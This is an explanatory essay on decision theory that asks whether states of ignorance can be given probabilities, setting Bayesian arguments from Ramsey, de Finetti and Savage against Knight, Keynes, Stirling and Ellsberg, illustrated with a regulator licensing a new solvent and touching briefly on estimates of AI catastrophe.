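# Can ignorance be given a probability? The Bayesian and risk-analytic case, the replies, and estimates of AI catastrophe

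## What is in dispute, and the ideas needed to follow it

Risk analysts attach probabilities, numbers from 0 to 1, to the things that might go wrong with a technology or a policy. Some theorists of precaution hold that nobody can do this in a state they call ignorance, where people know neither the probabilities nor all the possible outcomes. Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of belief, reply that a person can always name a number, and many risk analysts agree. The dispute developed in environmental and health regulation. It also matters for artificial intelligence, since researchers now publish estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or comparable lasting harm caused by AI.

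Suppose a company applies for a licence to sell a new industrial solvent. The regulator's staff suspect two harms. The solvent may damage the liver, as similar older compounds do, and laboratories have studied those compounds for decades. It also leaves a residue in river water that no earlier product left. A staff biologist worries that this residue could stop fish from breeding, but she has no data on how likely that is. There may also be a third harm that nobody has thought of. The regulator still has to decide, because refusing the licence is also a decision and would leave factories using the old solvent.

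### Probability as a degree of belief

The liver is the easy case. A toxicologist who knows the older compounds might be 10% confident that the new solvent damages the liver at the doses workers will receive. Her 0.10 is a subjective probability, or credence, which is how strongly a person believes something given what they know. It describes her state of mind, not a frequency. The solvent either damages livers or it doesn't, and a colleague with different information could reasonably say 0.03. Statisticians call her credence a prior because she holds it before anyone has tested the solvent itself.

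Now a laboratory tests the solvent on rats. Assume that this test comes out positive for 80% of the solvents that harm human livers and also, wrongly, for 20% of those that don't. Bayes' theorem gives the credence she should hold after a positive result:

P(harm, given a positive test) = P(positive test, given harm) × P(harm) ÷ P(positive test)

The top line is 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08. The bottom line adds the two ways of getting a positive test, from a harmful solvent and from a harmless one, which gives 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.26. Her new credence is 0.08 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.31. This is about three times her original credence, but she still thinks the solvent is probably harmless because she started out thinking it was nine times as likely to be harmless as harmful. A negative test would have lowered her credence to about 0.03.

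Bayesians usually get from a credence to a decision by calculating expected utility, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Suppose the licence brings benefits worth 10 units, and liver damage, if it happens, does 40 units of harm, leaving a net loss of 30. Refusing the licence counts as zero. Before the test, granting the licence has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6, so the regulator should grant it. After the positive test, the expected utility falls to about −2, so the regulator should refuse. Refusing is better whenever the probability of harm is above 0.25. A regulator who uses this calculation can therefore have reason to refuse even when harm is unlikely, and need not wait for proof.

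The biologist has no such experience with the fish. A Bayesian would ask her for a vague prior, one that spreads her belief widely over the possibilities. She might treat every answer to the question "what fraction of exposed fish becomes sterile?", from none to all, as equally likely. Her probability that the next exposed fish is sterile is then one half. A colleague who started with the same prior, but has since examined 98 exposed fish and found 49 of them sterile, also has a probability of one half. Suppose they examine ten more exposed fish together and find one sterile. By Bayes' theorem, her probability drops to 2/12, about 0.17, while his drops only to 51/110, about 0.46. Her full prior shows how little she knew at the start, which the probability of one half alone does not. Much of the later argument is about whether a prior of this sort can express everything that people mean by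 not knowing.

### Knight and Keynes

The best-known case for treating some unknowns differently comes from economics. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" only for the kind they can't. He wanted to explain why businesses make profits. A champagne producer knows that bottles will burst, but roughly the same proportion bursts every year, so the loss becomes a fixed cost like wages. Fire insurance does the same for buildings by pooling the losses of many owners. Knight argued that such hazards can't account for profit, because a well-organised business turns them into ordinary expenses, and that profit comes from the hazards nobody can pool.

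He sorted probabilities by how people arrive at them. People can calculate the chances for a perfect die, and they can find the chance of a fire by counting how many buildings burn. In the remaining cases they can only estimate, because they have no valid basis for grouping the case with others. For example, a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory is in a situation too unlike anyone else's for a table of past results to help. Writers now speak of Knightian uncertainty when people can list the outcomes but have no sound basis for their probabilities.

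Knight conceded more to the other side than his reputation suggests. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* he insisted that businessmen form probability judgments about unique cases, and even judge how far to trust their own estimates. He imagined two men in front of an urn. One knows only that it holds red and black balls, while the other knows that there are three red balls for each black one. If the first man has to bet, Knight wrote, he must act as if the chances were equal. When just one instance is at stake, Knight saw "no difference for conduct between a measurable risk and an unmeasurable uncertainty". But he denied that the manufacturer's estimate is a probability in the objective sense that the die's is. On this he disagreed with the economist Irving Fisher, who held that probability is always an estimate. Knight still thought the difference was one of degree, since people hardly ever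 lack all basis of comparison. His distinction is therefore about how good the grounds for a number are, and it is compatible with the claim that one can always name a number.

Knight also included one sentence, "for completeness", on events so revolutionary and unexpected by anyone that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgment. These are unconceived possibilities, like the solvent's third harm.

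Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of the previous year, went further. He saw no scientific basis for calculating the probability of matters such as a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead, or when a new invention would become obsolete. "We simply do not know," he wrote. (Some writers date the line to 1921, the year of Knight's book and Keynes's *Treatise on Probability*, but it comes from the 1937 article.) He did not count roulette as uncertain in this sense, and he considered the weather only moderately so. Keynes added that people still have to act, and that they behave as if they had done an expected-utility sum. In practice they assume that the present will continue, trust current prices, and copy one another. He thought judgments made this way were flimsy and liable to sudden collapse. His complaint was about the quality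 of the numbers people act on, and it concerned outcomes he could list.

### Stirling's four states of knowledge

Andy Stirling, a professor of science policy at the University of Sussex, separates not knowing the probabilities from not knowing the outcomes. Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, sets out the possible combinations as a square, and uses "incertitude" as an umbrella word for all four of its corners. With the solvent filled in, the square looks like this:

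| | People can characterise the outcomes | People cannot agree on the outcomes, or do not know them |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound basis for probabilities** | Risk: liver damage, known from related compounds | Ambiguity: whether the loss of a fish that nobody catches counts as a harm |
| **No sound basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty: the residue's effect on breeding | Ignorance: a harm that nobody has thought of |

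In this square, "uncertainty" has Knight's meaning. Ambiguity is disagreement about what the outcomes are or how to value them. It can persist after the event, since two people may watch the fish disappear and still dispute whether anything bad has happened. (Economists often use "ambiguity" differently, to mean unknown odds.) Stirling adds that where values diverge, rational choice theory doesn't guarantee that analysis will lead to a single best policy.

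Ignorance is the main reason he gives for precaution. His examples are the thinning of the ozone layer, BSE or "mad cow disease", and endocrine disruptors, which are chemicals that interfere with hormones. He argues that the mechanisms themselves came as a surprise in all three cases, so the problem was missing categories rather than a badly calculated probability. A paper from IIED, a research institute for environment and development, describes two of the cases. Nobody expected the human disease that BSE causes until scientists recognised that BSE could pass to people. With endocrine disruptors, the discovery that they were toxic in a new way mattered more than how toxic they were.

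In *Nature* in 2010, Stirling wrote that dissenting voices had given early warnings of the ozone and BSE hazards, which official assessments had failed to treat as possible risks. The hazards can therefore be called unexpected only if that description refers to a different year or to different people. *Twelve late lessons* (2001), by analysts at the European Environment Agency, an EU body, distinguishes cases where the knowledge exists somewhere in society but has not reached the people deciding from cases where no one has it. Better communication can cure the first condition but not the second, and only the second poses a deep problem for probability.

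Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding, and Practising, the Precautionary Principle*, traces Stirling's scheme to Wynne's own work of 1992, which Stirling then developed. The IIED paper names still earlier sources. Ortwin Renn, a risk analyst and former president of the European branch of the Society for Risk Analysis, found the scheme convincing. In Renn (2003), *Review of “The Precautionary Approach to Risk Appraisal”*, he judged that conventional probabilistic modelling suits problems of risk and, to a lesser degree, uncertainty, but that ambiguity and ignorance call for other kinds of science.

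Critics tend to overlook Stirling's own caveat that the square is a heuristic for drawing attention to different aspects of incertitude, not a taxonomy. The four conditions usually occur together, as they do with the solvent, and he regards their names as secondary. This protects him from the complaint that real cases don't sort neatly into boxes. But if nearly every decision involves some ignorance, a regulator can't use the presence of ignorance alone to decide when to stop calculating. Yet Stirling also writes that these kinds of incomplete knowledge are "by definition" beyond probabilistic analysis, which is a much stronger claim than a heuristic needs.

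### The precautionary principle

The square is meant to support a policy called the precautionary principle. Its most widely accepted wording is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this principle, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

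A Bayesian can accept this, since in the solvent example expected utility favoured refusing the licence at a probability of 0.25, well short of certainty. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, classes the Rio wording as a weak and fairly uncontroversial version of the principle. It likens stronger versions to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The literature has never settled on one version, and *Unifying ‘the’ Precautionary Principle?* (2022) points out that decision rules proposed in the principle's name give conflicting advice about the same case.

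Stirling reads the precautionary principle as a call for regulators to look harder, compare alternatives, and apply the same scrutiny to every option, including doing nothing. He does not treat it as a decision rule, so the result may be a ban, but it may equally be monitoring, labelling or a liability scheme. The Rio Declaration does not address whether ignorance is a separate state of knowledge, so someone can accept its Principle 15 and reject the square.

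The European Environment Agency joined the two in *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a volume of case studies on hazards that authorities were late to act on. The chapter took its initial framing from a European project to which Stirling had contributed. Its first lesson is that public bodies should respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk. Stirling and Wynne were both among the volume's editors, so the chapter shows an institution adopting their idea but does not test it independently.

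The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to the same volume leave out ambiguity and match each remaining state to a type of action. Risk calls for prevention, such as removing asbestos dust from workplaces. Uncertainty calls for "precautionary prevention", as with antibiotics in animal feed, which the agency's analysts linked to resistance in people without being able to say how probable it was. Ignorance calls for precaution proper, as with the effect of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases once common in refrigerators and aerosols) on the ozone layer before 1974, and mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, before 1959. In the agency's *More or less precaution?*, part of a second volume published in 2013, David Gee restored ambiguity and added two more states. One, indeterminacy, covers uses of a technology that nobody could predict, such as X-ray machines in children's shoe shops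 in the 1950s. He also added ignorance to the agency's working definition of the precautionary principle, along with requirements for an appropriate strength of evidence and for weighing the pros and cons of acting and of not acting.

Nearly all the agency's examples of ignorance include the date it ended, because a surprise can be listed only after it has happened. A regulator considering the solvent application has no such hindsight, so the agency proposes looking for warning signs that do not depend on knowing the harm. Staff can measure how long the residue lasts in water, how far it travels and whether it builds up in animals. If it lasts for decades and spreads everywhere, any harm it does will be hard to undo. CFCs would have failed this test long before anyone connected them with ozone. A defender of probability could reply that persistence is evidence, which the regulator can use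 to set a prior probability of harm and update it.

### The objections and the counter-charge

Critics of this definition of ignorance say that a person can always assign a probability, even to the third harm. They assign it to the proposition that none of the listed possibilities is true, known as the catch-all hypothesis, and a regulator who grants the licence has in effect treated that probability as small. Stirling writes that outside the corner marked "risk" probabilities "do not exist", and credits the phrase to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti. But de Finetti, a founder of the Bayesian view, meant that probabilities exist only as degrees of belief and never as features of the world. On his account the solvent has no "real" probability of harm in any corner of the square, though people can have credences in all four. The two camps are therefore partly answering different questions.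 Stirling asks whether the evidence supports a number that other experts ought to accept, while the Bayesian asks whether a person can coherently hold one.

Critics also say that the categories only rename vague priors. The biologist's evenly spread belief about the fish already shows that she knows next to nothing. If "uncertainty" means a widely spread prior, and "ignorance" means a prior with a good share of belief on the catch-all, then the new words describe no new state of knowledge, and no special way of deciding follows from them. To answer this objection, a defender of the categories must identify some aspect of not knowing that no prior can represent. The obvious candidate is the unimagined harm, because a prior has to be spread over some list of possibilities.

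A further objection is that the category of unimagined harms permits precaution without limit. Any product might do a harm nobody has thought of, so if that is a reason to hold back the solvent, it is a reason to hold back everything. The category may even permit contradictory precautions, since the old solvent could have unimagined effects too. *Logical fallacies persist in invasion biology* quotes with approval the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who called the precautionary principle "paralyzing" for a related reason: there are risks on all sides, so it forbids both action and inaction.

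Wynne reproduces an exchange from a public meeting in London in 2001 about genetically modified plants. A member of one government advisory body asked the chair of another, which advised ministers on releasing such plants, whether people could reasonably worry about "unknown unknowns". The chair asked which ones. When told that nobody could specify them in advance, he said that he could not respond, and he declined to attach any warning about them to his committee's advice. "We can't proceed on the basis of imaginings from some fevered brow," he said. Wynne presents this as a scientist failing to understand the limits of his own knowledge. But the chair's reply can just as easily be read as the third objection, that a committee has to tell one application from another and an unspecified worry applies equally to all of them.

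Those who defend the category reply that confident numbers have obscured real surprises. According to the European Environment Agency, every activity in its 2001 case studies had undergone some formal or informal assessment of risk, but the assessors neglected the near certainty that something would fall outside the assessment. This claim establishes that some assessment took place and did not consider the harm, but "informal" covers a great deal, and nothing in the claim shows that anyone gave an ozone hole a small probability and was wrong.

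Stirling's 2010 evidence came from 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different ways of generating energy, a field he considered among the most mature in quantitative risk comparison. Many of the studies reported tiny ranges of uncertainty or none. Yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude, and the ranges overlapped so much that a government could have used them to justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Someone who read only one of the reports would not have known this. This is good evidence of overconfidence, and wider ranges would be a fair remedy for it. Wider ranges would not have helped with CFCs, because before 1974 no assessor was estimating ozone loss, so there was no figure to put a range around.

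## Formal arguments that a probability can always be assigned

Critics who claim that a person can always name a probability, even for the solvent's third harm, rely on two mathematical arguments about choice. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently developed the first in the 1920s, and the American statistician Leonard Savage published the second in 1954. Both derive a person's probabilities from the choices she would make, and neither needs the record of similar cases that Knight thought the manufacturer lacked.

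### The betting argument

De Finetti measured a person's belief in an event by the price she would put on a bet. Suppose a ticket pays 1 if some event A happens and nothing if it doesn't. If she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at 0.60, her probability for A is 0.60. He kept the stakes small so that her feelings about large sums wouldn't distort the price. According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, he regarded every event as a one-off, even a coin toss, so a new solvent posed no special difficulty for him.

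Suppose she also offers 0.60 for the opposite ticket, which pays 1 if A does not happen. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays 1.20 and collects only 1, because exactly one ticket pays out, so she is certain to lose 0.20. If she had priced the tickets at 0.40 each, the bookmaker would have bought both from her for 0.80 and she would have had to pay out 1, again losing 0.20. She avoids a certain loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

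Prices for compound events can guarantee her a loss too. Say she values the ticket "the residue lasts less than a year" at 0.20, "it lasts from one to ten years" at 0.30, and "it lasts less than ten years" at 0.60. The bookmaker sells her the last ticket for 0.60 and buys the other two from her for 0.50, so she loses 0.10. She can't win it back, because whenever her own ticket pays 1, she owes 1 on one of the tickets she sold. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and a bookmaker can make one against anyone whose prices break the rules of probability. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately proved the converse, that no finite set of bets guarantees a loss to a person whose prices obey the rules.

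The Dutch book argument requires a person's probabilities to be consistent with each other, but it doesn't determine which probabilities she should have. Someone who prices A at 0.99 and not-A at 0.01 is as safe from a sure loss as someone who does the reverse. The argument also assumes that she has a single price at which she would take either side of a bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several objections. The simplest is that she can decline to bet. Another is that if a difficult theorem is true but unproved, any price below 1 exposes her to a sure loss, even though 0.5 may reflect her evidence far better.

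A Bayesian can answer that a regulator cannot avoid deciding, since refusing the licence is also a decision. That seems right, but a single decision reveals very little. A regulator who licenses the solvent has acted like someone whose probability of liver damage is below the threshold of 0.25, but that probability could be 0.24 or one in a million.

Keynes argued similarly in 1921 that an underwriter who accepts a premium shows only that he thinks the risk is smaller than the premium. Lloyd's of London would insure almost anything, and later defenders of subjective probability nonetheless cited its cover against the capture of the Loch Ness monster as proof that any event can have a probability. Feduzi, Runde and Zappia, in *De Finetti on the Insurance of Risks and Uncertainties*, report Keynes's further observations that different brokers quoted different premiums on the same evidence,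 and that the rate rose when more people asked for cover, although the event had become no more likely.

### Savage's theorem

To get from inequalities to a number, one needs many choices. Savage therefore considered a person who ranks every possible act. In his framework a state is a full description of how the world might turn out, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. Granting the licence, for example, yields a net loss of 30 in the states where the solvent damages livers and a gain of 10 in the others. He then laid down conditions on the ranking:

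- She can compare any two acts (completeness), and if she ranks f above g and g above h, she ranks f above h.
- If two acts have the same consequences whenever some event fails to occur, her choice between them doesn't depend on what those shared consequences are. This is the sure-thing principle, which Daniel Ellsberg later attacked with choices between urns.
- If she prefers one consequence to another, she prefers it whichever event brings it about.
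- If she would rather stake a prize on A than on B, she would do so for any other prize as well.
- She is not indifferent between all consequences.
- She can divide the states into events so small that changing an act's consequence in any one of them never reverses a strict preference.

A seventh, technical axiom covers acts with infinitely many possible consequences. Savage proved that if a person's ranking of acts satisfies the axioms, it matches a ranking by expected utility, with exactly one probability function and a utility function that is fixed once its zero and unit are chosen. *On rereading Savage* (2021) explains that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already derived utilities from preferences but took the probabilities as given, whereas Savage derived both at once.

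The biologist can find the number by imagining a drum of 1,000 numbered balls, each of which she thinks is equally likely to be drawn. She chooses between winning a prize if the residue stops fish breeding and winning the same prize if the ball drawn is numbered 300 or lower. If she chooses the drum, she tries again with 200 winning balls instead of 300, and so on. Suppose she prefers the fish bet when 118 balls would win, but prefers the drum when 119 would. Her probability is then between 0.118 and 0.119, and a drum with more balls would narrow that range.

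But this procedure only works if she has an answer every time. If she can't say which bet is better anywhere between 50 balls and 400, it never reaches a number. The completeness axiom rules this out by assuming that she can always compare the two bets. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare state this axiom together with transitivity and justify both only as a "Usual rationality assumption". But the mathematician Robert Aumann thought in 1962 that completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory.

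According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Decision Theory*, whether completeness holds depends on what "prefers" means. If it only means "would choose", completeness holds automatically, because a person who must pick a bet will pick one. If it means "judges to be better", completeness is doubtful. In the first case, the resulting probability may reflect only arbitrary picks. In the second, it would reflect a belief, but the axiom then assumes what Knight's followers deny. Savage's theorem therefore can't refute someone who reports no definite belief, although it shows what that person has to give up.

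Even a person who satisfies every axiom may not think in probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* point out that other descriptions can fit the same preferences. Someone could hold beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10, combine them with utilities by a suitably altered formula, and still make exactly the same choices.

The theorem also starts from a fixed list of states, so it gives no probability for a harm missing from that list. The last axiom also requires states rich enough to be finely divided. A commenter on the forum post *a summary of savages foundations for probability* objected that this is a condition on the world and hardly a requirement of rationality. The objection is fair but not very damaging, since anyone can enrich the states by adding a long series of coin tosses.

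### Friedman, Sunstein and Elster

The economist Milton Friedman used Savage's work to dismiss Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. In his textbook *Price Theory* (1976), he said he had not referred to the distinction because he did not believe it was valid. "We may treat people as if they assigned numerical probabilities to every conceivable event," he wrote. Treating people "as if" they did so may be good enough for an economist who wants to predict what they will buy, but it is much less clear why a regulator should care that an observer could describe her this way.

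Sunstein replies that Friedman is not really arguing with Knight, who was concerned with objective probabilities. He gives the example of his two Labradors. An observer could infer subjective probabilities from how they treat cars, strangers and odd noises, but nobody would conclude that dogs never face uncertainty. Sunstein also draws on the philosopher Jon Elster, who wrote in 1983 that a political scientist could no doubt be induced to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but doubted that anyone would contemplate acting on it. Elster argued that it is not rational to act on such numbers just because an interviewer can always elicit them.

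The Norwegian example is persuasive partly because nobody has to do anything about Norway in the year 3000. Suppose instead that a foundation's trustees must choose between two versions of a charter meant to last a thousand years, one of which works slightly better under a democracy and the other slightly better under a dictatorship. Whichever they pick, they will be acting as if the probability of democracy were above or below some threshold. Elster's warning still applies, since they would be foolish to trust the political scientist's 0.62 merely because he was able to produce it. But a Bayesian will ask what they should use in its place, and the warning provides no alternative.

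Sunstein applies the same thought to artificial intelligence. He asks whether the probability that AI will do horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and on what basis a Bayesian could choose. Yet he also believes that pure Knightian uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually give at least a range, such as between 1% and 5%. In practice, his position is therefore closer to Friedman's than he suggests in his reply.

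In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) turn Elster's doubt into a claim about rationality. They argue that a prior chosen without any information is arbitrary, and that admitting this can be more rational than pretending otherwise. Elsewhere they describe a student who is certain that he is a genius and, when he fails his exams, concludes that his professors are too dim to understand him. He can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and update by Bayes' theorem throughout, and still be deluded. They conclude that rational belief involves a compromise between internal coherence and having reasons that justify the belief. The example shows convincingly that coherence isn't sufficient, but it doesn't follow that someone with poor reasons should have no probability at all.

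### Roser's argument

The philosopher Dominic Roser tried to settle this point in *The Irrelevance of the Risk-Uncertainty Distinction* (2017), a paper about climate policy. He began by distinguishing three senses of "having" a probability. An objective probability is a feature of the world, such as the chance that a radioactive atom decays within an hour. An epistemic probability is how strongly the available evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone thinks. A subjective probability is a person's actual degree of confidence in the claim.

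He first sets the objective sense aside, because people must be able to follow a decision rule with the information they have, and they can't use a chance that nobody knows. He notes that the distinction still fails if objective probabilities don't exist, as de Finetti held, because nobody would ever have one and every decision would fall into the same category.

In the two remaining senses, Roser argues, policymakers almost always have probabilities, since they nearly always have some evidence and some opinion. *Risk and uncertainty*, an online essay that defends his position, compares two ranges for the number of people a new virus will kill, zero to one million and one trillion to one trillion plus one million. Anyone can say that the first is likelier, because the second exceeds the population of the Earth. The essay uses this example to argue that even "unique" events come with some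 relevant information. The example does show that total ignorance is very rare, but ruling out an absurd answer is much easier than choosing between 2% and 20%.

A follower of Knight can reply that the claim was only ever about well-grounded probabilities. Roser accepts that policymakers often lack these, and that climate policy would then count as a case of uncertainty, but he denies that this matters. He compares an official who throws away a poorly grounded probability to a visually impaired pilot who closes her eyes because her sight is weak. He argues that if weak evidence is the best there is, ignoring it can't improve the decision.

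Roser supports this by pointing out defects in rules that try to do without probabilities. The rule of preferring options with known odds looks sensible when one urn has 50% winning tickets and the other has an unknown share, but perverse when the first urn has only 1%. Maximin, which ranks options by their worst outcome, barely distinguishes between climate policies, because the worst possible outcome of almost any of them includes human extinction. Its defenders therefore restrict it to "realistic" outcomes. Roser replies that "realistic" just means "not highly improbable", so they are already using probabilities.

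These arguments are compatible with precaution. According to the *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics*, Roser thinks governments should follow precautionary intuitions even when they have probabilities. He also admits that he has ignored how badly people handle numbers, and that a crude precautionary rule might therefore work better in a real ministry.

Roser's case against discarding weak evidence is hard to fault. However, the pilot may see that the runway is somewhere to the left without seeing the exact angle. She should use what she sees, but Roser gives her no reason to invent an angle. Similarly, someone who calls a catastrophe "realistic" judges that it is not highly improbable, which is a judgment of probability but not a single number. Roser's argument refutes the view that people facing uncertainty have no probabilities at all, but leaves open whether those probabilities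 must be precise.

### Is ignorance only a vague prior?

Many Bayesians think they can represent even how little information a probability rests on. Baron (2017), in *Uncertainty and Probability within Utilitarian Theory*, argues that the distinction between risk and unknown odds is a matter of perception and that utilitarian theory does not need it. The economist David Schmeidler complained in 1989 that a probability does not reflect the amount of information behind it. *Towards a Bayesian Theory of Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hosni, 2012) quotes his observation that two symmetric alternatives each get a probability of one half, whether the information about them is scarce or abundant.

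Schmeidler is right about the single number. Suppose the biologist thinks the residue sterilises either 20% or 80% of exposed fish, and considers both equally likely. Her probability that the next fish is sterile is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. A colleague who is certain the figure is 50% also has a probability of 0.5, and both would pay 0.50 for a ticket on the next fish. A probability over probabilities can always be averaged into a single probability this way, and only the average matters for one bet on one fish.

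The difference appears as soon as there is more than one fish, as it did when the biologist's credence moved further than her experienced colleague's. Statisticians often describe beliefs about an unknown fraction with a Beta(a, b) distribution, in which a and b work like running counts of sterile and fertile fish. The probability that the next fish is sterile is a ÷ (a + b). The biologist's evenly spread prior is Beta(1,1). If she had since examined 99 sterile and 99 fertile fish, she would hold Beta(100,100). One more sterile fish adds 1 to the first count:

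| Belief about the fraction | Next fish is sterile | Next two are both sterile | Next fish is sterile, after seeing one sterile fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1,1) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Beta(100,100) | 1/2 | about 0.251 | 101/201, about 0.502 |

This can change what a regulator ought to do. Suppose a licence is worth 6 units minus 10 times the fraction of fish that become sterile. With an expected fraction of one half, it is worth 1, so under either belief the regulator should grant it if she must decide today. Now suppose she can first test one fish for free. Under Beta(1,1), a sterile fish lowers the licence's expected value to about −0.67 and she refuses it, while a fertile fish raises it to about 2.67 and she grants it. Her average result is about 1.33 instead of 1, so the test is worth about a third of a unit. Under Beta(100,100), she would grant the licence whatever the result, so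 the test is worth nothing. Vague beliefs therefore give a Bayesian a reason to investigate before deciding, which is much of what Stirling wants from precaution.

Under the principle of indifference, people treat possibilities as equally likely when they have no reason to favour any of them. What counts as "evenly spread" then depends on how they divide up the possibilities. The standard illustration, from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, is a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre. If all lengths are equally likely, the probability that the next cube's side is at most half a metre is 1/2. But such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square metre, so if all face areas are equally likely, the probability is 1/4. Its volume is at most an eighth of a cubic metre, so if all volumes are equally likely, the probability is 1/8. The three measures describe the same cubes, and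 someone who knows nothing about the factory has no reason to prefer one of them.

The biologist has the same problem. If she spreads her belief evenly over the fraction of fish that are sterile, her probability that the next fish is sterile is 1/2. She could instead spread it evenly over the fraction of breeding pairs in which both fish are sterile. If fish pair at random, that fraction is the square of the first, and her probability becomes 2/3. If she spreads her belief evenly over the fraction of pairs in which both fish are fertile, it becomes 1/3. In the licensing example above, the licence is worth 1 unit under the first description, about −0.67 under the second and about 2.67 under the third, so whether she grants it depends on which description she uses.

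This problem also arises in real analyses. Roser cites a 2001 *Science* article in which Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper treated various future emissions scenarios as equally likely because the UN's climate panel had declined to give probabilities. On that assumption, the panel could have raised the probability of high emissions just by writing more high-emission scenarios.

A Bayesian has two replies. The first is that data soon make the choice of prior unimportant. After 98 fish, of which 49 are sterile, the first two of the biologist's priors give 0.500 and 0.505. This reply is correct, but precaution is usually about what to do before the data exist. The second reply is that subjective Bayesians never needed the principle of indifference, because they can ask the biologist what she believes and take that as her prior. This avoids the paradox, but the prior then represents her opinion. If she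 has no opinion about which description to spread her belief over, a vague prior doesn't represent that, because choosing the prior means choosing a description.

The claim that ignorance is only a vague prior is therefore mostly right about unknown fractions and frequencies once someone has chosen how to describe them, but it is wrong about that choice. *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?* makes the related argument that Savage's axioms are more compelling when the list of states comes naturally with the problem than when an analyst has to construct it.

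### False precision and de Finetti's concessions

Stirling complained that each of the energy studies gave officials a precision that the field as a whole did not have. Publishing a full prior instead of its average would partly answer this complaint. But a vague prior is itself extremely precise. With Beta(1,1), the biologist must assign a probability of exactly one tenth to the residue sterilising between 30% and 40% of the fish, and no biologist in her position could justify choosing that figure over one ninth.

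In a 1962 paper with de Finetti, published in Italian, Savage wrote that he found it hard to insist on an exact figure for something like the probability of a war in the near future. De Finetti agreed that nobody can seriously attach a precise value to every probability, and claimed only that an adequate approximation is possible. Neither took this as a reason to change the theory. Savage called the vagueness "a truth, sometimes unpleasant but not curable by a new theory". De Finetti argued that if a probability is vague, the limits of its vagueness are vaguer still, so changing 0.3 to "between 0.2 and 0.4" replaces one doubtful number with two.

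De Finetti, who had worked for 15 years as an actuary at Assicurazioni Generali, rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty as too sharp in a 1967 book on insurance, but he saw some basis for it. According to Feduzi and colleagues, he thought that the cases Knight called risks are those in which different people or insurers arrive at nearly the same probability. They agree about dice and house fires because they have the same symmetries or statistics to go on. On this reading, people also have probabilities in the cases Knight called uncertainty, but they disagree to varying degrees, and insurers may be unwilling to offer cover.

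Uncertainty about a probability also has consequences that an insurer can calculate. Suppose she is considering 10,000 separate policies against the same kind of accident, and half her experts put the probability of a claim at 0.001 while the other half say 0.003. She averages them to 0.002 and expects 20 claims. If she knew that 0.002 was correct, the number of claims would typically differ from 20 by about 4 or 5. But if one group of experts is right, she should expect either 10 claims or 30, and the typical deviation from 20 rises to about 11. Selling more policies won't remove this added uncertainty, because an error in the probability affects all of them at once. She therefore has reason to charge more than the average suggests, and she can work this out with ordinary probability theory.

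De Finetti's reading fits Stirling's energy studies well, since the problem there was that competent analysts disagreed. It also helps with an objection from Itzhak Gilboa, one of the three economists who described the deluded student. Gilboa argues that if someone could reason her way to a probability, she could persuade others by the same reasoning, and the probability would no longer be merely subjective. De Finetti could accept this and say that agreement comes in degrees.

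He and Savage even found some use for ranges. The statistician Cedric Smith had shown in 1961 that a person can consistently buy a ticket below one price, sell it above a higher one, and refuse to trade in between. They did not accept that an individual's opinion could be indeterminate in this way, but they thought Smith's method might help where someone knows an opinion only in part. The two cases they singled out were a person in something like a state of split personality and a group that has to reach a decision together, as most regulators do.

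## Formal arguments for a range of probabilities instead of one number

De Finetti and Savage saw a use for ranges only when a person was undecided or a committee was divided. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, gave a reason to use them more widely. He described choices that are inconsistent with any single probability, and found that careful people made them and stood by them.

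### Ellsberg's urns

Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but the player has no idea how many there are of each. She wins $100 if she draws the colour she is betting on, and nothing otherwise. Many people would rather draw from the first urn, whether they are betting on red or on black.

Let p be her probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Her choice on red requires p < 0.5, and her choice on black requires 1 − p < 0.5, which means p > 0.5. No number satisfies both. How much she values $100 makes no difference, because every bet has the same prizes. The few people who prefer the unknown urn both times contradict themselves in the same way, with the inequalities reversed.

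A vague prior that favours neither colour doesn't explain her choices, because only its average matters for a single draw, and that average is one half. Maximin doesn't explain them either, because the worst outcome of every bet is $0. Ellsberg placed these unknown odds between ordinary risk and complete ignorance, because the player knows that the urn holds only red and black balls.

His other example tests Savage's sure-thing principle directly. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. People often prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, yet prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The second pair differs from the first only in that yellow also wins both bets, so reversing the preference violates the principle.

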